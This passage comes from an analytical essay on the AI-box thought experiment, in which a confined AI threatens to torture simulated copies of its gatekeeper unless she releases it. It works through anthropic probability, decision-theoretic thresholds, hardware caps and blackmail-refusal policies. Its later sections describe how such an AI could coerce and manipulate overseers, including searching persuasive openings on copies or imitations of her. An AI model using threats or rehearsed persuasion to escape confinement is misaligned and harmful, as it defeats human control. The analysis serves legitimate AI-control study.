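Weatherson's other objection involves infinity. If Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates and numbers them, Elga's principle gives each number a probability of zero, although the person is certain to have one of them. Standard probability theory forbids this. Even the possibility of infinitely many people causes trouble. Suppose Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures his prisoner on a six. On any other roll, he releases the prisoner, makes two duplicates and rolls once for both. He keeps doubling the batch this way until he rolls a six. Each prisoner faces a one-in-six chance of torture, but whenever the game ends in torture, the last batch makes up more than half of everyone who took part.

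On a machine with a finite budget, the doubling must stop after a fixed number of rounds. Some games then end with nobody tortured, and the two calculations agree. Weatherson himself says that the infinite cases aren't a conclusive argument.

The objection about uncertainty is harder for a defender of the formula to avoid, but the gatekeeper has two answers to it. First, the exact odds are easy to justify when the number of copies is known. If a hundred people, 99 of them copies, each bet that they are copies, 99 will win. Second, she has to decide within minutes, and Keynes, whom Weatherson quotes on uncertainty, says that the need to act compels people to behave as if they had calculated proper probabilities.

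Neither answer gives a value for r, so this looks like a clear case of uncertainty in Weatherson's sense. If K is a million and she can say only that r lies between one per billion and one per thousand, her credence of being real lies somewhere between 0.1% and 98.9%. The AI could then no longer tell her that she is probably a copy, but she couldn't be sure that she isn't one.

In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson also criticises Bostrom's own version of the principle. He distinguishes five readings and argues that two are false, two don't lead to Bostrom's conclusion, and the fifth leads to it only with an extra assumption that we have no reason to believe.

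### Does someone at a real meter have better evidence?

The indifference principle and the looser rule both assume that the real gatekeeper and the simulated ones have the same evidence. Some philosophers deny this. On Timothy Williamson's view, as Weatherson describes it, a person's evidence depends on what she knows. The real gatekeeper sees a server and knows it is there, while a simulated one only believes it is. If so, the real gatekeeper's evidence rules out her being simulated, however many simulated people there are. John Campbell goes further, holding that two people who look at duplicate coffee cups in duplicate prison cells have different experiences because they see different cups. On that view, Elga's indifference principle would hardly ever apply.

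Weatherson thinks fewer people will accept Elga's principle because of these theories, but he doesn't rest his case on them, and Elga presumably rejects them. In *The simulation argument* (2005), Bostrom replied to Weatherson on this issue and on how the argument differs from the old puzzle about brains in vats. According to Birch, Bostrom accepts that his principle constrains a person's credences only before she takes her evidence into account. The remaining dispute is whether she has any evidence that she is real.

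Elga responds to the better-evidence view by arguing that confidence in the existence of duplicates defeats the evidence. Someone who remembers no tickling in the last five minutes can normally trust that memory, but not if she knows that she forgets tickling at once. Likewise, a gatekeeper who is sure that many simulated people are looking at a meter like hers can't rely on how real it looks. Chalmers (2024), in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, also maintains, against objections from Christopher Peacocke, that we can't know we aren't in a simulation. But someone who doesn't know that she isn't simulated can still reasonably think it very unlikely that she is.

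There is also a practical objection to trusting the meter. If everyone in her position does so and rK is 1,000, a thousand people are wrong for each one who is right. Those who think the real gatekeeper has better evidence can accept this. Elga's Dr. Evil considers a crude version of this reply, that it would be "tough luck" for the duplicate to be as certain as he is.

An intermediate position, which Elga credits to James Pryor and rejects, is that belief in duplicates weakens the evidence without destroying it. The formula can accommodate this. Suppose that what the gatekeeper sees makes being real w times as credible as being any one simulated person. Her credence of being real becomes

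w / (w + k + rK).

With k = 0.01 and rK = 1, a w of 10 raises the gatekeeper's credence that she is the real one from about 50% to 91%. If rK is 1,000, the same w leaves her credence at 1%, and she would need a w of about 9,000 to reach 90%. On Williamson's view, w is in effect infinite for the real gatekeeper. On Elga's, it is 1 once she is sure that the copies exist.

Philosophers haven't settled which is right. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas, 2024) gives a new argument that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, and examines how far it depends on the assumption that people with the same inner experience have the same evidence. Elga's syllabus for a Princeton seminar, *Decision Theory* (2025), lists the paper in a session on the simulation argument, scepticism and "cognitive instability", which occurs when a belief undermines the grounds for holding it. A gatekeeper who concludes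 from news about data centres that she is simulated in one has this problem, because she then has no reason to believe the news.

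## How low must the cap be to change what the gatekeeper should do?

The gatekeeper probably won't settle these disputes about evidence before she has to answer the AI, but she can still work out how confident she would have to be that she is a copy for giving in to make sense. Elga thinks Dr. Evil should surrender because his plans aren't worth the risk of torture, and Azhar and colleagues agree as long as he fears the torture more than he enjoys his plans. The gatekeeper has more to lose by giving in than Dr. Evil does, since a hostile AI that gets out could harm everyone.

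### Weighing the torture against the release

Let p be her credence that she is a copy, H the harm a copy suffers for refusing, and L the harm done if the AI gets out. To put H and L in the same units, she can ask how many years of torture she would accept to keep the AI confined. On the simplest test, she should yield if

p × H > L.

Suppose her answer is 20 years. If she is sure there are eight copies, p is 8/9, and a threat of more than 22.5 years passes the test. With 69,000 copies, the threshold is barely above 20 years. Armstrong's thousand years far exceeds both thresholds.

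An expected number of 0.01 copies could mean that one machine in a hundred runs a single copy. A hundred real gatekeepers are then in the same situation as one simulated gatekeeper, so p is 1/101. The threat now has to exceed 2,020 years, so a thousand years is too little. The AI can make up for the low number by threatening something about a hundred times worse, which is no harder to say. If the gatekeeper knows that there are no copies, p × H is zero whatever the AI threatens.

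The test counts the full L against yielding, even though a copy can't release anything, because exact copies make the same choice. If she yields, the original yields too. Causal decision theory counts only what her own act causes, so it would include L only if she is the original. The condition for yielding would then be p × H > (1 − p) × L, which simplifies to H > L/N for N copies.

| Expected number of copies | Credence of being a copy | Harm needed if the copies' choices count together | Harm needed if only her own act counts |
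|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No harm is enough | No harm is enough |
| 0.01 | 0.99% | 101 L | 100 L |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.125 L | 0.125 L |
| 69,000 | 99.999% | 1.000014 L | 0.000014 L |

By the test in the last column, 69,000 copies would make her yield to a threat of less than three hours of torture. Each candidate would think her own choice almost certainly harmless, and the original would let the AI out for the same reason. One commenter under Armstrong's post also started from the fact that millions of copies will reason as she does, but concluded that she should refuse in case she isn't a copy. Counting the full L is the safer test for her.

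On that test, the first copy has most of the effect, so a cap helps the gatekeeper mainly by making it unlikely that any copies exist.

The number of copies matters more to a gatekeeper who cares about each copy as much as herself. She would compare N × H with L, so 69,000 copies would count 8,625 times as much as eight. One commenter objected to this kind of sum on the grounds that the copies get a vote too. The commenter argued that if a trillion copies would each choose torture over releasing the AI, their suffering doesn't outweigh their choice.

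### Averaging over uncertain costs

The gatekeeper doesn't know how many computing resources one copy needs, so she doesn't know N. Suppose she divides her probability among three possibilities for the eight-GPU server after 30 days, and assumes that the AI runs as many copies as it can.

| What a copy needs | Her probability | Copies, N | Share of the expected number | Share of the credence that she is a copy |
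|---|---|---|---|---|
| A byte for every synapse, so none fits | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^15 FLOP per subjective second, with the synapses compressed | 9% | 69,000 | 6,210 | 9% |
| As little as a language model that imitates her | 1% | 10 million | 100,000 | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | 106,210 | 10% |

The gatekeeper should work out N/(N + 1) for each possibility and average the results, weighted by probability, which gives 10%. If she instead put the expected number of copies, 106,210, into N/(N + 1), she would be 99.999% confident that she is a copy, although she thinks there is a 90% chance that no copies exist. A possibility she considers only 1% likely accounts for 94% of that expected number. If the copies that need the least computing power needed a thousandth as much, the expected number would rise to 100 million, but her average credence would stay at 10%.

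Elga's rule requires this order because it doesn't change her probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The self-indication assumption does change them and gives exactly the 99.999%, so a gatekeeper who accepts that assumption can't rely on the cap probably being low.

If p is 10%, a threat of more than 200 years passes her test, so a threat of 1,000 years is enough. If she also thinks only one in ten AIs that could run the copies would have done so, p falls to 1% and the threshold rises to 2,000 years.

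The 10% is useful even to people who reject Elga's rule, because the gatekeeper's credence in being a copy can't exceed her credence that copies exist. If Weatherson is right that she can assign only a range, the range runs from 0 to at most 10%. Azhar and colleagues think an equal split between original and duplicate is reasonable but not compulsory. In their analysis, if Al is 90% confident that he is Al, waking up in Elga's variant, where only one of the two wakes, should raise his credence in heads from 10% to 50%. These credences are consistent. A gatekeeper who knew that one copy existed and was 90% confident she wasn't it would hold out until the threat exceeded 200 years, compared with 40 years if she split her credence equally.

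### The hardware also limits the torture

The AI can name any H it likes, but it can deliver only what its hardware can compute. Say the machine can supply A subjective days of torture in total, divided equally among N copies. Each copy gets A/N, and the gatekeeper's expected torture is

N/(N + 1) × A/N = A/(N + 1).

The gatekeeper's expected torture is highest if the AI runs a single copy, when it is A/2, where A is the subjective time the server can simulate. At the standard estimate the server can simulate 240 subjective days in 30 days, so the expected torture is at most 120 days. If the AI uses the same computing power to run 5,300 copies and tortures each for an hour, the expected torture is less than an hour. Both are well short of 20 years.

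Several commenters compared Armstrong's threat to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger claims he can do so much harm that paying him seems justified even if there is only a tiny chance he is telling the truth. A limit on A stops the AI from raising H indefinitely.

Uncertainty about how much computing a copy needs matters here too, because A grows as copies need less. If an imitation that needs 2.7 × 10^11 FLOP per subjective second could suffer, the server's processors could supply about 2,400 years of torture in a month. At 1% probability, that adds 12 years to her expected torture, while the 9% case adds only 11 days. Her total would be under 20 years, but at 2% it would be over. In practice the chips couldn't run one imitation that fast, because they can read its 54 gigabytes of parameters only about 500 times a second, which is enough for 500 tokens a second, or 100 times real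 time. At that speed, any one imitation could undergo about eight years of torture in a month, and 1% of that is a month.

As with the number of copies, no such limit applies to an AI that escapes and acquires more machines.

### Outnumbering the AI's copies

A gatekeeper can also lower p by arranging for other copies to exist. The commenter who wanted her to win the "brain race" proposed that she later build a friendly superintelligence, which would spend a significant fraction of a galaxy's resources on these "defensive simulations". Each copy who refuses would get a surprise party and then a blissful existence.

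Suppose the server has run 69,000 copies and the friendly superintelligence will run a billion. Someone in the gatekeeper's position then has about a 1 in 14,500 chance of being a copy the AI will punish. If L is still 20 years, yielding makes sense only if the AI threatens more than 290,000 years of punishment.

This defence needs a cap because the gatekeeper has to know how many copies to outnumber. The processors of Colossus 2 could run 9.5 billion conversations in a month, and a billion friendly copies set against that many would still leave her with a 90% chance of facing punishment. That site could run the billion friendly conversations in about three days at the standard estimate, but giving each copy one happy year afterwards would take it about 900 years. Keeping that promise would need far larger machines than anyone has.

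It also depends on whether she can believe it. Somebody has to build a friendly superintelligence, and it has to honour what she resolved in a locked room. If she gives this a 1% chance and is sure of the AI's 69,000 copies, averaging gives

p = 0.99 × 99.999% + 0.01 × 0.007% ≈ 99%.

The promise of a billion copies has lowered her credence by one percentage point. Under the self-indication assumption, the same promise would lower it to 0.7%, so this defence is most effective under the assumption that makes the AI's threat most alarming.

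Keeping the promise would take a lot of resources, and by then the danger would be over. *You can in fact bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* discusses a related bargain, in which people who survive the arrival of AI simulate AIs that took over and reward those that spared humanity. It acknowledges that the reward uses up planets that people could otherwise fill "with wonder and joy", which makes the bargain a bad deal for total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. Defensive simulations waste less, since the resources go to people who enjoy them. Another commenter in Armstrong's thread pointed out that somebody has to release at least one AI to carry out the plan.

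The proposal's author admitted that it fails for anyone who thinks torture is far worse than bliss is good, and advised such people to give up that view. The objection is strongest for someone who wants to reduce suffering in general, because adding happy copies does not reduce the suffering of the AI's 69,000 victims. A gatekeeper worried only about herself does benefit, because the added copies make her less likely to be one of the victims.

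The defensive copies would suffer too. Each has to hear the threat to be in the gatekeeper's situation, and a billion frightened conversations add up to 9,500 subjective years. *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, a forum post that shares Turchin's idea of relieving past pain by simulating happy continuations of it, claims in an update that its scheme can avoid creating new moments of suffering. The gatekeeper can't avoid creating them, because she needs copies that share her fear.

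### Refusing every threat

The author of the 2007 blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* had outlined a similar way to deter AIs. He or she doubts that Elga himself would surrender in Dr. Evil's position, but admits that nobody can test this. Many of Armstrong's readers were sure they would refuse, and some had a reason that doesn't involve counting copies.

Yudkowsky wrote that he always presses the reset button in such situations and so will never find himself in one. An AI that knows him well enough to simulate him knows that the threat will fail, so it has no reason to make it. He suggested a general rule of ignoring all blackmail while accepting offers that benefit both sides, but said he wasn't sure how to derive it because it relied on parts of decision theory that nobody had worked out yet.

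Under the theories he had in mind, an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside someone else's prediction. In Newcomb's problem, the standard illustration, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave behind a thousand dollars in an open one. Players who leave the thousand do better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Similarly, a policy of refusing can benefit the gatekeeper even if the AI predicts her only roughly, provided its threats depend at least a little on what it expects her to do.

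How well the policy deters also depends on what a failed threat costs. Threatening is worthwhile for the AI if

r × G > C,

where r is the chance that she yields, G is what the AI gains from release, and C is what it loses by trying. If she merely says no and walks away, C is close to zero, and an r of one in a million may be enough to tempt it. Resetting the machine makes C large.

A firm policy also changes what she should infer from hearing a threat. Suppose that beforehand she gives a 10% chance to the AI being able to predict her, that an AI with this ability would threaten a known refuser 1% of the time, and that one without it would do so half the time. Once she hears the threat, the 10% falls to

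0.1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.2%.

If running faithful copies of her requires that ability, p is at most 0.2%, and the threat would have to exceed 9,000 years. Another commenter drew the opposite inference, arguing that an AI that can simulate her gains nothing from a failed attempt, so if it makes the threat at all, the real gatekeeper will give in. Which inference is right depends on how sure she is of herself, and Yudkowsky and Corwin persuaded many people who had volunteered to refuse them.

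Others pointed out that the AI can commit itself too. If it has already resolved to threaten everyone and to punish every refusal, her policy doesn't deter it, and both sides lose. One commenter concluded that whoever makes a commitment known first has the advantage. Wei Dai asked why either side would bother to verify the other's commitment when it would be better off not knowing.

The rule also needs a way to tell a threat from an offer. If an AI is torturing people because it enjoys it, its offer to stop in exchange for something benefits both sides. If it began the torture to make the offer, the offer is blackmail. Wei Dai proposed comparing each deal with what would happen if the two sides ignored each other, but a commenter saw no reason to treat doing nothing as the natural baseline. On that view, if someone offers 100 paperclips to an AI that wants paperclips, the offer can be described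 as a threat to make 900 fewer than they could.

A gatekeeper who accepts Yudkowsky's policy of refusing needs no cap. If she is only half persuaded and the machine might hold eight copies of her, then under the expected-value test she should yield to a threat of a thousand years of torture, but under the policy she should refuse. If she can show that p is below 2%, she should refuse that threat under both, and she doesn't have to choose between theories that their own advocates call unfinished. The policy also helps if her cap fails, for example because she missed some machines, but only against an AI that takes her likely answer into account.

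### Searching for the words that would persuade her

An AI that could carry out Armstrong's threat might not need to make it. One commenter observed that if the AI can run several million perfect simulations of the gatekeeper in roughly real time, it can find out by trial and error what to say to get her to release it.

When the AI uses copies to search for a persuasive opening, each additional copy raises its chance of success. Suppose one opening in 10,000 would persuade the gatekeeper and the AI tries a different one on each faithful copy. With N copies, the chance that at least one opening works is 1 − 0.9999^N. That is 0.08% for eight copies, about 9% for the 900 that the server could run from outside storage, and 99.9% for 69,000. A cap of eight would make this kind of search almost useless, though it would hardly weaken the torture threat.

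The AI could also search without faithful copies. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Mimetic models* describes AI systems that imitate how a particular person behaves. The server could run ten million conversations with such imitations in a month, so her cap on faithful copies does not limit these rehearsals.

Imitations are less accurate than faithful copies. Suppose an imitation gives in to half of the openings that would persuade the real woman and to 1% of those that wouldn't. Because useless openings are far more common, an opening that works on the imitation has only about a 0.5% chance of working on her, though that is 50 times the chance for an opening picked at random. Running the same imitation again wouldn't help much, because it would repeat its mistakes. A faithful copy doesn't make those mistakes, so a low cap is worth having even for a gatekeeper who ignores every threat.

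Another commenter wondered whether he might be a simulation that the AI was using to test escape attempts. If the AI tests 69,000 openings on copies and uses only the successful one on the original, then a gatekeeper who has heard the AI out and still wants to refuse is almost certainly a copy in a failed test. She can't release anything, and the AI gains nothing by torturing her, because it has already learned that the opening failed.
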